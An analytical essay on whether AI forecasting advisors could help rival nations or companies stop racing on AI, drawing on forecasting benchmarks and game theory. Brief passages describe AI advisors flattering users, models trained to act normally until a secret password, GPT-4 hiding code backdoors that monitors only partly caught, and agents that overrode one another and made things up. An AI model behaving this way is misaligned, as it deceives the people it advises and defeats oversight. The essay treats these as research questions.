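The best AI systems forecast public events in the next few months about as well as the best people. ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the superforecasters and systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. The p-value for Cassi AI's system was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 41 per cent of the time. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems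 were between 0.14 and 0.16.

The forecasting site Metaculus found a similar change when it set a team of AI systems against ten professional forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025 the AI team scored −20.03, where zero would mean equal accuracy. In the first months of 2026 it scored −1.25 over 99 questions, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. Nine of the ten professionals still individually beat every AI system. Then in September, for the first time, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that other AI systems came second and fifth. It also reported that one company charges a few dollars for a forecast that takes ten minutes, while a team of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week.

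Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects to the comparison with superforecasters in *Not So Fast* because ForecastBench last collected their predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found a different problem with the questions that ForecastBench takes from prediction markets, which is that forecasters can see the market price. As of August, 442 of the forecasters with enough results to test had done worse than that price, and none had reliably beaten it. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest, so their near-tie on these questions may mainly show that neither improves much on a public price. Good Judgment's objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus Cup, where the human forecasts were made at the time, though not necessarily by the best forecasters in the world.

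Even if the best systems have fully caught up, an estimate of q is an unusual forecast because it is conditional. A government needs to know what would happen if it raced and what would happen if it didn't. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year before the post, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expect steady improvement but think the systems still trail top superforecasters.

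A correct answer to a conditional question can also mislead. Governments may be more likely to race when the technology looks safe. Catastrophe would then seem rarer in worlds with a race, even if racing always made it more likely. To test whether AI systems can tell causation from correlation, the institute uses Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which nobody can do with a real arms race.

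Both human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI has since solved one. Forecasters usually do well by starting from how often something has happened before and adjusting a little. This works badly when the past is a poor guide, and for a catastrophe that has never happened, they have no past rate to start from.

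Shulman acknowledged part of this difficulty in his 80,000 Hours interview. He noted that a developer can train an AI on what happens to a million different workers because their lives are largely independent, but the answer to a question about the 2008 recession also reveals much about unemployment and health in the same years. He expects very capable systems to do much better than today's economists at such questions, but not as well as if they could study billions of planets with different economies. Wars between great powers and races for new weapons are also few and connected, so an advisor would have the least practice at the forecasts that matter most here.

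A government might not need a precise estimate if q were far from the threshold. If its best estimate were 0.9, an error of 0.2 would not change the game. But if A's advisor estimated q at 0.35 and B's estimated it at 0.45, A would expect 3.25 from racing alone and would still be tempted to race, while B would be willing to go Slow with a partner it trusted. Two honest advisors could easily disagree by this much, however good their tournament scores, and their governments would then believe they were in different games.

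The advisor would also have to judge what the rival intends. Tournament questions are mostly about things that become public, and bots answer them by reading news and official documents. But a rival's plans may be secret, or its leaders may not have decided yet. The forecast can also change the outcome. If A's leaders hear that B will probably race, they may race themselves, and B may race in response.

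*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of strategic judgement in AI models, avoids this difficulty by spelling out the situation. In one scenario a defence minister asks about limits on autonomous weapons, and the question includes how the country would fare if both sides signed a treaty and if both accelerated. Other arms races in the test are written as stag hunts. A real minister would need the advisor to work out which of the two games the country was in, and choosing well when the payoffs are given would be little evidence that it could do this.

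### Reasons to distrust the advisor

Even if an advisor estimates q well, a principal who cannot check the estimate still has to decide whether to believe it, and may worry that the advisor is flattering them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* complains that today's chatbots sometimes work out a user's opinion from earlier conversations and repeat it back. Leong, in *An Overview of "Obvious" Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, thinks the danger is especially great for questions of wisdom, because their wording tends to reveal what the asker already believes. A president who asks how to win a race, for example, probably already favors racing.

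Good results in forecasting tournaments show that an AI system can find an accurate answer, but not that it would give that answer to a leader who doesn't want to hear it. A bot in the Metaculus Cup has no user to please, and its forecasts are scored against what happens. The same underlying model might behave differently when advising a leader who has already promised the country victory, especially if its developer trained it on people's ratings of its answers.

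The maker's commercial interest is another reason to doubt an advisor. Shulman imagines a government asking ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and receiving a proposal that suits OpenAI very well. An AI company that profits from moving quickly would similarly benefit from a low estimate of q. Some leaders will suspect the opposite, that safety researchers have built an advisor that exaggerates the danger.

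The direction of the suspected bias matters as much as its size. Suppose A's leaders think there is a 10 per cent chance that q is 0.7, and that otherwise it is 0.2. Their advisor reports 0.7. If they suspect it might report 0.7 whatever the truth, they must be at least 83 per cent sure it is honest before their own estimate of q reaches 0.4. If they fear only that its maker trained it to play down danger, they can believe the warning at once, because a system with that bias would not have given it. A warning is therefore most convincing from an advisor whose maker would lose money if people acted on it, and reassurance from the same advisor is very weak evidence of safety.

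The principal often won't know for years whether the advice was good. Leong points out that people disagree about what wisdom is and can usually confirm it only by watching many kinds of decisions over a long time. Even a clear forecast of a single event is hard to judge afterwards. If an advisor puts the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent and the catastrophe doesn't happen, the estimate may have been right or far too high. Goldhaber adds the problem of "truth-washing". Every developer has a reason to advertise its AI as truthful, and buyers may be unable to tell which ones are. A government could judge an advisor by its record on easier questions, but it would be assuming that skill and honesty on those questions carry over to the hard ones.

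### Comparing answers across political lines

Shulman's remedy is the procedure mentioned earlier, in which opposed parties each train an AI to predict accurately, look inside it and compare answers. Computer scientists on the left and on the right could each start from an existing model or build their own. They would then use interpretability techniques, which are methods for examining what happens inside a neural network. This is supposed to show what the model relies on to make predictions, as distinct from what people might like to hear.

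A long policy argument may involve a hundred small judgements, and someone who slants each of them a little can reach almost any conclusion. Few voters or politicians have time to check every judgement. If rival camps follow the same short procedure and get the same answer, an outsider doesn't have to follow the argument to see that they agree. Shulman thinks newspapers could then report what the truth-tracking systems had found, alongside the claims of interested parties. Anyone who misreported the result would be easy to catch, because others could run the procedure themselves.

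For questions that events cannot settle, Shulman would have researchers develop rules of good reasoning and keep those that improve accuracy on questions with known answers. One such rule is to ask whether a conclusion would look as convincing if it favoured the other side. There must be few rules, so that nobody can build the desired answers into them. Researchers would then train an AI to deceive people while appearing to follow the rules. If it failed and an honest AI succeeded, people would have grounds to trust the rules on harder subjects. Shulman mentions a related experiment in which GPT-4 tried to hide backdoors, or secret means of access, in computer code. The researchers' methods for catching it only partly worked.

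Nobody has run the whole procedure on a political dispute, but there is some evidence on whether rival developers' systems converge. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI forecast all 104 matches and place an imaginary $100 bet on each. The models differed in calibration and decision quality even when their predictions did not differ. This is encouraging for Shulman as far as the predictions go, but it also suggests that two advisors could agree about q and still recommend different things.

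Alexander tested two commercial forecasting systems, built by FutureSearch and Preseen, and found similar agreement. He asked how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The systems gave estimates of 7 and 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 per cent. He also asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. The systems gave estimates of 1 and 2.2 per cent, which differ by only 1.2 percentage points, though one is more than twice the other.

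Agreement counts for less if the systems make the same mistakes. Suppose A's and B's advisors are each right 80 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and both answers start out equally likely. If their errors are independent and they agree, the shared answer is right about 94 per cent of the time. If they always err together, the figure stays at 80 per cent. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own research and other work, recommends combining models from different families, and reports that some developers add a particular model because its errors overlap less with the others'. That would be unnecessary if the leading models already erred independently. Chatbots from rival companies learn from much the same internet, whereas the scientists in Shulman's dinosaur comparison can examine different rocks with different methods.

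Shared errors would matter most on the subject in dispute. Human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress, so a Chinese and an American advisor could agree on an estimate of q and both be wrong. Questions about football matches or the common cold wouldn't show whether the models share a political slant either. Shulman suggested that conservatives might trust Grok more than rival models because Elon Musk's company, xAI, made it, though he admitted it was unclear how much Grok differed from them. He would be most impressed if Grok told conservatives true things they did not expect to hear, and ChatGPT did the same for progressives.

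People don't always take good advice, even when they have no political reason to resist it. In the chip-trading experiment described earlier, players often changed or ignored useful suggestions. The Metaculus review cites a more encouraging study of forecasting, in which 991 people's predictions became 24 to 28 per cent more accurate when they had an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. People in these studies didn't have to give up a cherished belief or admit a mistake in public.

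Alexander's reaction to the treaty forecast may be closer to what would happen in politics. He supports the campaign for such a treaty, and when both systems gave it almost no chance, he decided that they weren't good at that kind of question. He may well be right, given their record on AI, but he acknowledged that he had been writing about other people's stubborn refusal to trust AI forecasters, then rejected them himself the first time they challenged his view of the world. A president with a favourite weapons programme could make the same argument about an unwelcome estimate of q. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, suggests that learning how to use forecasts may be a bigger challenge than making them accurate.

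Shulman answers that top leaders don't have to wait for the public. They can have allies build or audit their advisors, and they have a strong reason to listen, since leaders who misjudge events may lose power. This is plausible where a leader wants results and has no fixed view about how to get them. It also means that only a small number of people need to be convinced. But if each leader trusts only an advisor built by loyal subordinates, neither side has much reason to believe what the other's advisor reportedly found, so they lose some of the benefit of comparing answers.

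Shulman expects the procedure to be fairly easy once the technology is mature and any country can train its own advisor from textbook knowledge. The hard cases come earlier, when one country or company is ahead. The laggard can't build an equally good system to check the leader's claims, and the leader is reluctant to hand over its model because the model is the source of its bargaining power. Even a government that had the model could not be sure it was trustworthy, since a developer can train an AI to behave normally until it receives a secret password. Shulman recommends research on finding or disabling such triggers, and wants people whom each faction trusts to help build and audit the systems.

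Until that work succeeds, the side that is behind has good reason to be wary of alarming news from the leader. Suppose A is ahead and knows that q is 0.2. If A persuades B that q is 0.7 and that both should therefore go Slow, A can race alone and get 4. An honest rival who believed q was 0.7 would give the same warning, so B can't tell from the warning alone whether it is true.

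## How advice becomes a shared expectation

The argument for AI advisors is most likely to hold when the two sides are in an assurance game. Suppose both have heard and believe an accurate estimate that puts q above 0.4, so neither wants to cheat a partner it trusts. A still needs enough confidence that B will also go Slow.

To see how much is enough, let p be the probability, in A's judgement, that B goes Slow. If A goes Slow, it averages 3p, because it gets 3 when B does the same and nothing when B races. If A races, it averages 5(1 − q)p + (1 − q)²(1 − p). Going Slow is the better choice when p is greater than

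(1 − q)² ÷ [(1 − q)² + 5q − 2].

| q | What A gains by going Slow if B goes Slow | What A loses by going Slow if B races | How sure A must be that B will go Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 87 per cent |
| 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 55 per cent |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 33 per cent |
| 0.7 | 1.50 | 0.09 | 6 per cent |

At q = 0.41, A gets 3 if both go Slow and 2.95 if it races alone. So A gains only 0.05 by going Slow if B does too, but gets 0.35 less than it would by racing if B races. A should therefore go Slow only if B is at least about seven times as likely to go Slow as to race. Both sides would do far better going Slow together than racing together, when each gets only 0.35, but that difference doesn't affect the threshold because A can't choose B's move.

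### Risk dominance

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called an action risk dominant if it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other player is equally likely to take either action. Race is risk dominant at q = 0.41 and q = 0.45, where a side needs to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival will go Slow before doing so itself. Slow becomes risk dominant at about q = 0.46, and remains so at q = 0.5. Between 0.4 and 0.46, both sides going Slow is a stable outcome that each prefers, but a side with no idea what its rival will do should race.

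Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, tested whether people behave this way. Students at Brown University played 16 versions of the stag hunt at once, for 15 rounds, with a new partner in each round. In two versions, hunting the stag was worthwhile only if a player was at least 86 or 89 per cent sure that the partner would hunt it too, much as in the race game at q = 0.41. In the last round, 21 per cent of the students hunted the stag in the first of these versions and 11 per cent in the second. In a version where the required certainty was 55 per cent, as at q = 0.45, 36 per cent of the students hunted the stag. Where it was 31 or 32 per cent, close to the figure for q = 0.5, 96 per cent did.

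Risk dominance still did not fully predict what players chose. In one version, hunting the stag was the better choice for a player who was only about 44 per cent sure that the other would hunt it too. The share hunting the stag rose above 90 per cent in one session of that version and fell below 20 per cent in another. The payoffs were identical, so the two groups had probably learned to expect different things of one another. Students also hunted the stag much more often when they played a single version instead of sixteen together, even when the hare was risk dominant in that version.

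An advisor could make trust easier just by supplying a better forecast. If both sides had thought q was 0.41 and learned that it was 0.5, the confidence each needed in the other would fall from 87 to 33 per cent. But if only A learned this, B would still need to be 87 per cent sure of A, and A would have to allow for B's hesitation.

### Private advice and common knowledge

Suppose that each side's advisor privately reports that q is 0.45. A's leaders now understand the danger, but they don't know what B's leaders have heard. Perhaps they see an 80 per cent chance that B's advisor reached the same conclusion, an 80 per cent chance that B's leaders would believe it, and an 80 per cent chance that leaders who believed it would trust A enough to go Slow. Multiplying these gives A only about 51 per cent confidence that B will go Slow, and A needs 55 per cent to do the same. B's leaders may be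 making the same calculation about A. Both sides could therefore keep racing despite having excellent advisors, even though each would stop if it were slightly more confident in the other.

The two governments might not solve this even by exchanging messages until no reasonable doubt remained. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that a long exchange can still fall short of common knowledge, and that this can change what players should do. In its example, two players face one of two possible games, and only one player learns which.

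The same problem can arise in the race game. Suppose q is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.45, and only A's advisor finds out which. If q is 0.45, A's computer automatically sends B's computer a message. B's computer automatically confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does.

If q is 0.2, A races, because racing gives it a better outcome whatever B does. If B receives no message, it is 99 per cent sure that q is 0.2 and that A is racing, so B races as well.

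Now suppose that A knows q is 0.45 and has sent the message, but has had no confirmation. Either the message or B's reply got lost. The message is very slightly more likely to have been lost, since B could reply only if it arrived. A is therefore 49.7 per cent sure that B received the message, and knows that B will race otherwise. That is less than the 55 per cent A needs, so A races.

B is in the same position if it has received and confirmed the message but heard nothing more. It puts the chance that its confirmation arrived at 49.7 per cent, and it knows that A races without one. So B races too, and the same reasoning applies after every later confirmation. Even if fifty messages get through, both sides race and get 0.30 each instead of the 3 they could have had.

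The argument depends on Race being risk dominant at q = 0.45. If the dangerous value of q were 0.5, A would need to be only 33 per cent sure of B, so 49.7 per cent would be enough, and both sides could settle on going Slow after one message. The exchange of confirmations fails in the cases where the sides most need reassurance.

Real leaders would probably stop well before the fiftieth step of this reasoning and treat several confirmations as enough. That would be a mistake by the logic of the game, but both sides would benefit if they both made it. An AI advisor that could follow the reasoning to the end might be less likely to make that mistake.

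A simpler remedy is to inform both sides in the same way. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who does this, and shows that the players can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough. Suppose a mediator in the race game sends each side its own message when q is 0.45, and each message independently has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost. A side that receives the message is 99 per cent sure that the other has it too, so both can go Slow. The scheme would work even if 45 per cent of the messages were lost, but at q = 0.41 it would work only if no more than about 12 per cent were lost.

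*Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's problem can persist among more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. One joint briefing might therefore help several governments in a race more than a long series of visits between pairs of them. Advisors could prepare that briefing, but if each advisor reports only to its own government, the governments still lack an event that everyone knows everyone saw.

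### What a mediator can recommend

The game theorist Robert Aumann showed in 1974 how players who decide separately can each have reason to follow a mediator's recommendations. In a correlated equilibrium, the mediator picks a plan at random, using probabilities everyone knows, and tells each player only their own part. As with the mediators described earlier, no player gains by disobeying if the others obey.

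*Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two players each decide whether to stand firm or yield. If both stand firm, each gets 0. If only one stands firm, that player gets 9 and the other gets 3. If both yield, each gets 7, but this isn't an equilibrium, because either player could get 9 by standing firm. In the equilibrium where both players choose at random, each averages 5.4.

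Suppose a mediator chooses with equal probability among three plans: A stands firm and B yields, B stands firm and A yields, or both yield. A player told to stand firm knows that the other has been told to yield, and gets 9 by obeying and 7 by disobeying. A player told to yield knows only that the other is equally likely to have been told to stand firm or to yield. Yielding averages 5 and standing firm averages 4.5, so this player obeys too. Each player then averages 6.33, more than the 6 they would get by tossing a coin to decide who yields.

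The secrecy matters because a player who knew that both had been told to yield would stand firm and take the 9. The mediator also can't recommend too often that both yield. If it did so 80 per cent of the time, a player told to yield would be 89 per cent sure that the other was yielding too. Standing firm would then average 8, against 6.56 for obeying, so the player would ignore the advice.

A mediator can therefore help players choose among stable outcomes and create some stable arrangements that they couldn't reach without it. But it can't make them follow a recommendation if they would gain by ignoring it. In the race game, recommending Slow to both sides is a correlated equilibrium when q is above 0.4, but below that no arrangement of secret recommendations can persuade either side to go Slow.

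Even when a mediator's recommendation is sound, there is another equilibrium in which everyone ignores it. If A expects B to disregard the advice, A has little reason to follow it, so the advice works only if the players expect each other to follow it. They may develop this expectation with experience. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) simulates a stag hunt in which the mediator's recommendations are almost random at first. The simulated players soon learn to follow them, and the recommendations then move gradually towards advising both to hunt the stag.

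The same issue arises for companies whose AI systems advise many people at once. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) points out that advice may suit a user's preferences and still fail when that user considers what others are being advised. It treats correlated equilibrium as the natural standard for recommendations that people will follow. An advisor that optimised its principal's position without considering the advice the other side receives could fall short of that standard, even if it were perfectly loyal and its forecast were correct.

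### Recommendations in the laboratory

People often miss an outcome that would be better for all of them when nobody recommends it. In the minimum-effort game, each member of a group decides how much effort to make, and the lowest effort limits what everyone earns, as the slowest worker limits a production line. Everyone does best when all make the greatest effort. That outcome is an equilibrium, but so is everyone making the least effort. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) began a line of experiments in which groups tended to settle quickly on the least effort. Their caution is understandable, because doubts about each member add up, as they did on the easily spoiled lake.

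Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher (2009), in *Talking Ourselves to Efficiency*, tested whether advice could get groups out of this equilibrium. After playing, each group's members left advice for the people who replaced them. The experimenters made this advice private, almost common knowledge or common knowledge, and groups did best when it was common knowledge. *Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game* reports a different result for a game like the stag hunt, where most players reached the better outcome with a recommendation, whether it was common knowledge or nearly so, and most failed to reach it without one. A single clear recommendation may leave less room for doubt than advice from several former players. Publicity probably matters more when the advice is mixed or when one doubter can keep the group from the better outcome.

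Recommendations can also lead people to a worse equilibrium. *Credible assignments in coordination games* (van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio, 1992) studied recommended play. According to later research, up to half the players in this experiment and a related one followed advice that led them away from the outcome best for everyone. A mistaken or biased mediator could therefore do harm in an assurance game, because following bad advice is reasonable when others seem likely to follow it.

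Duffy and Feltovich tested how far this influence goes by having 192 people, mostly students, play Chicken for 40 rounds against changing opponents. In half the rounds, players received private recommendations, and everyone knew the probabilities behind them. Each group received one of four kinds. "Good" recommendations followed the three-plan scheme described above, and "Nash" recommendations worked like a coin toss to decide who yields. "Bad" recommendations were also a correlated equilibrium, but one that would leave both players worse off than having no mediator. "Very good" recommendations told both players to yield 80 per cent of the time. They offered the highest payoffs if both players followed them, but gave each player a reason to disobey.

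| Recommendations | Average payoff if both obey | Followed, all rounds | Match expected from players who ignore them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 6.33 | 73 per cent | 53 per cent |
| Nash | 6.00 | 67 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Bad | 4.80 | 54 per cent | 48 per cent |
| Very good | 6.80 | 60 per cent | 58 per cent |

The "very good" recommendations hardly changed behaviour. Both players yielded in 36 per cent of those games, compared with 34 per cent without recommendations, and over time people learned to ignore the advice. Aumann's theory predicts this, and it counts against the hope that rivals will go Slow simply because a respected advisor shows them how much they would both gain.

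People often didn't follow the advice, even when it was sound. If rivals in the race game followed a mediator 73 per cent of the time, each would have reason to go Slow at q = 0.45 but not at q = 0.41, where each would need to be 87 per cent sure that the other would follow the advice. The "good" recommendations also did not significantly raise players' earnings.

Rivals could also talk to each other directly. Aumann doubted that this would always help, because a player who plans to cheat has the same reason to promise cooperation as one who doesn't. In the race game at q = 0.45, for example, A gets 2.75 by racing alone and 0.30 if both race, so A wants B to go Slow whatever A plans to do. Charness (2000) nevertheless found that one-way messages led people to the better outcome in coordination games. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, players announced that they would cooperate and then rarely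 did.

These experiments used people or simple computer programs to deliver the advice. In *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025) had 129 people run imaginary firms in groups of three for 25 rounds. The more a group produced in total, the lower the price. An algorithm far simpler than a chatbot gave people recommendations, which it updated as they played based on the other players' last moves.

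In equilibrium, each firm makes 24.75 units and earns about 613 a round. If all three made 16.5 units, each would earn about 817, but if only two did, the third could earn 1,089 by making 33. The game therefore resembles a prisoner's dilemma. The experimenters gave some players honest advice about the best reply to their competitors, and gave others advice that they had secretly lowered by 8.25 units. These other players kept producing less than the equilibrium amount and earned more as a result.

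This is the most encouraging result for the idea that advice alone can improve on an equilibrium, but the players didn't know that the advice was biased. An intent-aligned advisor would have had to tell them that they could earn more by producing more. They also stayed in the same groups for all 25 rounds, so anyone who overproduced might have expected the others to respond. The extra profit came from customers, who would have paid higher prices in a real market, so an outcome that every player prefers can still be bad for people outside the game.

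In the same experiment, players converged faster with individual advice than with advice shared by the group. This may not count against the case for common knowledge, because the game had only one equilibrium and nobody needed help choosing between several. The individual advice was also better suited to each player's position.

### Preference cascades

Goldhaber thinks the public will form a shared expectation without a mediator, through the preference cascade described earlier. The economist Timur Kuran's work explains how such a cascade can happen. People hide what they want when they fear how others will react, which Kuran calls preference falsification. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) and earlier work, he used this idea to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe looked secure until shortly before they fell in 1989. Many citizens opposed them but hid it, so each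 saw mostly obedient neighbours.

Imagine ten scientists at a government laboratory who all privately want their country to stop racing. One will say so regardless of what the others do. Another will speak once one colleague has, another once two have, and so on, up to a scientist who will speak only after the other nine. Once the first scientist speaks, all ten eventually will. A second laboratory is identical, except that the scientist who was waiting for one colleague waits for two, so nobody joins the first speaker. A private survey would find unanimous opposition to the race in both laboratories, so it couldn't predict in which one everyone would speak out.

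Advisors might start the cascade in the quieter laboratory by revealing that everyone agrees. This would work only if the scientists trusted the report, knew that their colleagues had received it, and expected those colleagues to speak up as a result. An announcement to the whole laboratory would reassure them much more than private conversations between ten scientists and their separate advisors.

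Goldhaber suggests in a footnote that good reasoning may be enough to bring advisors into agreement, citing another of Aumann's results, the agreement theorem. Under this theorem, perfectly rational people who start with the same assumptions can't disagree about the probability of something if their estimates are common knowledge. But the theorem assumes this common knowledge, so it can't explain how people would come to have it. Goldhaber also recognises that real advisors won't be perfectly rational, which is why he lists shared epistemics as a separate condition.

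Some evidence suggests that AI systems can use their similarity to coordinate. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), language models did better at matching another player's choice when they learned that the player was a copy of themselves. Advisors built on the same model might therefore predict one another's conclusions quite well. But those predictions wouldn't show whether the people they advise had listened or wanted the same things. A shareholder in an AI company and a worker who expects to lose a job could accept the same estimate of q and disagree about whether to stop.

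A cascade also depends on people having hidden their opinions. Where people can freely tell a pollster that they want AI development to slow down, there may be little hidden opposition, and advisors would have to change people's minds rather than reveal what they already think. Hidden opposition is more likely under a repressive government, which could also censor the advisors or build its own. Once a cascade starts, some people join because silence has become risky. Kuran stressed that a revolution can create new preference falsification as well as end the old. An anonymous poll would therefore be better evidence of what people want, though a cascade would probably put more pressure on politicians.

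A cascade has one advantage over private advice, since a rival can see it. Suppose both governments know that q is 0.45, and A's voters force their government to go Slow while B's public stays quiet. If B's leaders are sure that A can't reverse course, they get 3 by going Slow and 2.75 by racing, so they go Slow too. A movement in one country could then end the race in both. If q were 0.2, B would get 4 by racing, so it would race, and the movement would leave A with nothing.

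## Why knowing the outcome may not change incentives

Shared expectations can end a race when each side prefers to go Slow if it trusts the other to do the same. The central objection to AI advisors concerns races in which each side would rather race even then. At q = 0, racing gives A 5 instead of 3 if B goes Slow, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. Suppose A has a perfect advisor that is loyal to A alone. The advisor foresees that B will reason the same way, so both sides will race and get 1 each when they could have had 3. It tells A's leaders this but still recommends Race, because A does better by racing whatever B does.

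Racing is good advice for A, which controls only its own move. If B races, going Slow would cut A's payoff from 1 to 0 and raise B's from 1 to 5. An advisor that recommended Slow would be making a mistake or putting B's interests ahead of A's. Better knowledge of B wouldn't help either. If the advisor were certain that B would go Slow, the case for racing would be stronger, because A's gain from racing would be 2 rather than 1. Concern for B could change the answer, but A would have to value B's payoff at least two-thirds as much as its own to go Slow when B does, and few governments care that much about a military rival.

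The same reasoning applies whenever q is below 0.4. At q = 0.2, two racers face a 36 per cent chance of catastrophe. Each side's advisor could report this figure accurately, convince everyone, and still have to recommend Race.

### Ten firms

A group of companies can be stuck in the same way as the households on the lake. Suppose ten firms are developing AI. A firm that slows down loses 4 units but gives each of the ten firms, including itself, a benefit of 1. Its restraint therefore produces a total benefit of 10, but the firm receives only 1 of that in return for the 4 it loses.

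| Other firms that slow down | A firm's payoff if it slows | Its payoff if it races |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | 0 |
| Four | 1 | 4 |
| Nine | 6 | 9 |

A firm loses 3 by slowing, however many others slow. Ten loyal advisors would therefore each recommend racing, and every firm would get 0, although each would get 6 if all slowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of game a public goods game, since it works as if the players paid into a common fund that grew and was then shared equally.

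One advisor serving all ten firms would tell them all to slow down. There is some evidence that this difference in loyalty matters for current AI systems. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single AI agent acting for several users with teams in which each agent acted for one user. The teams produced worse results for the group in every setting, even when the agents could talk to each other. But the agents also stalled, overrode one another and made things up, so much of the gap may come from poor teamwork.

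Information can help more if the benefit arrives all at once. Suppose slowing achieves nothing until eight firms do it, and then gives every firm 10. If exactly seven others are slowing, the next firm gets 6 by joining them and 0 by racing. An advisor that could tell a firm it was in that position would change the firm's decision. If fewer or more than seven others were slowing, the firm's choice wouldn't affect whether the total reached eight, so it would have no reason to slow.

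### Companies that already know

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress in the most advanced AI. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day. According to Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, the companies still see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, and none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage. A few days before the essay, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) published an article headlined *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would want someone else to impose a limit on both it and its rivals.

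This is weaker support for the objection than it looks, because a company in an assurance game would also refuse to slow down alone. But such a company would slow down if it were sure that its rivals had.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its policy for managing catastrophic risks, suggests that the company sees itself in an assurance game. Anthropic refuses to commit alone to the safety measures it recommends for the whole industry, citing a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while the rest carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. But it promises to delay its most capable models if necessary to match its competitors' safety, provided it has strong evidence that every competitor with similar models can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. It makes a similar promise for when it has a clear lead. A firm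 that wanted to exploit careful rivals would have no reason to keep the first promise, though it might still make it for the publicity. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the conditions hold.

Until February 2026, the policy implied that Anthropic would pause whenever it couldn't keep the risks acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, agree that the collective action problem is real and doubt that the company would ever have paused. They also point out that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted others to act. The ten-firm game leaves out this benefit because everyone in it already knows the payoffs. Anthropic also changed the policy because the old one gave it a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, since admitting it would have triggered expensive measures or a pause. A firm that has promised to act alone on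 bad news may be less willing to hear it from an advisor.

### Playing the game again

The usual reply to the objection is that rivals meet more than once. Suppose A and B play the race game at q = 0 every year, and each follows a rule called grim trigger: go Slow until the other side races, then race forever. Let δ be the weight that A puts on next year's payoffs compared with this year's, so that at δ = 0.9 a payoff of 1 next year is worth 0.9 now. If A keeps going Slow, it gets 3 every year, which is worth 3 ÷ (1 − δ) in total. If it races, it gets 5 this year and 1 in every later year, worth 5 + δ ÷ (1 − δ). Going Slow is at least as good when

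δ ≥ (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 1/2.

A gains 2 once by cheating and loses 2 every year after that. At δ = 1/2, the discounted future losses add up to 2, and at any higher δ they exceed the gain.

The weight A gives to next year's payoffs depends on both its patience and the chance of another round. If A values next year's payoffs at 0.7 of this year's and sees a 70 per cent chance that the contest will continue, the weight is 0.49 and A cheats.

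Punishment doesn't have to last forever. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments between computer programs that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move, won the first tournament. It won again against 63 entrants who had all seen the earlier results. But a milder punishment deters less. In the race game, Tit for Tat sustains cooperation only if the weight is at least two-thirds.

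The folk theorem in game theory is a more general result. Each player can guarantee itself some average payoff whatever the others do. In the race game this is 1, because a side can always race. If some pattern of moves would give each side an average of more than 1, then some equilibrium of the repeated game gives them the same averages, provided both care enough about the future. They could get 3 each by always going Slow, or 2 each by racing in half the years. But racing every year is also an equilibrium, so the theorem shows that cooperation is possible without showing that it will happen.

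If each side chooses between grim trigger and racing every year, a high enough weight turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

| Weight on next year | A's total if both follow grim trigger | A's total if it always races against grim trigger | How sure A must be that B follows grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 | 5.67 | No level is enough |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 100 per cent |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 50 per cent |
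| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 6 per cent |

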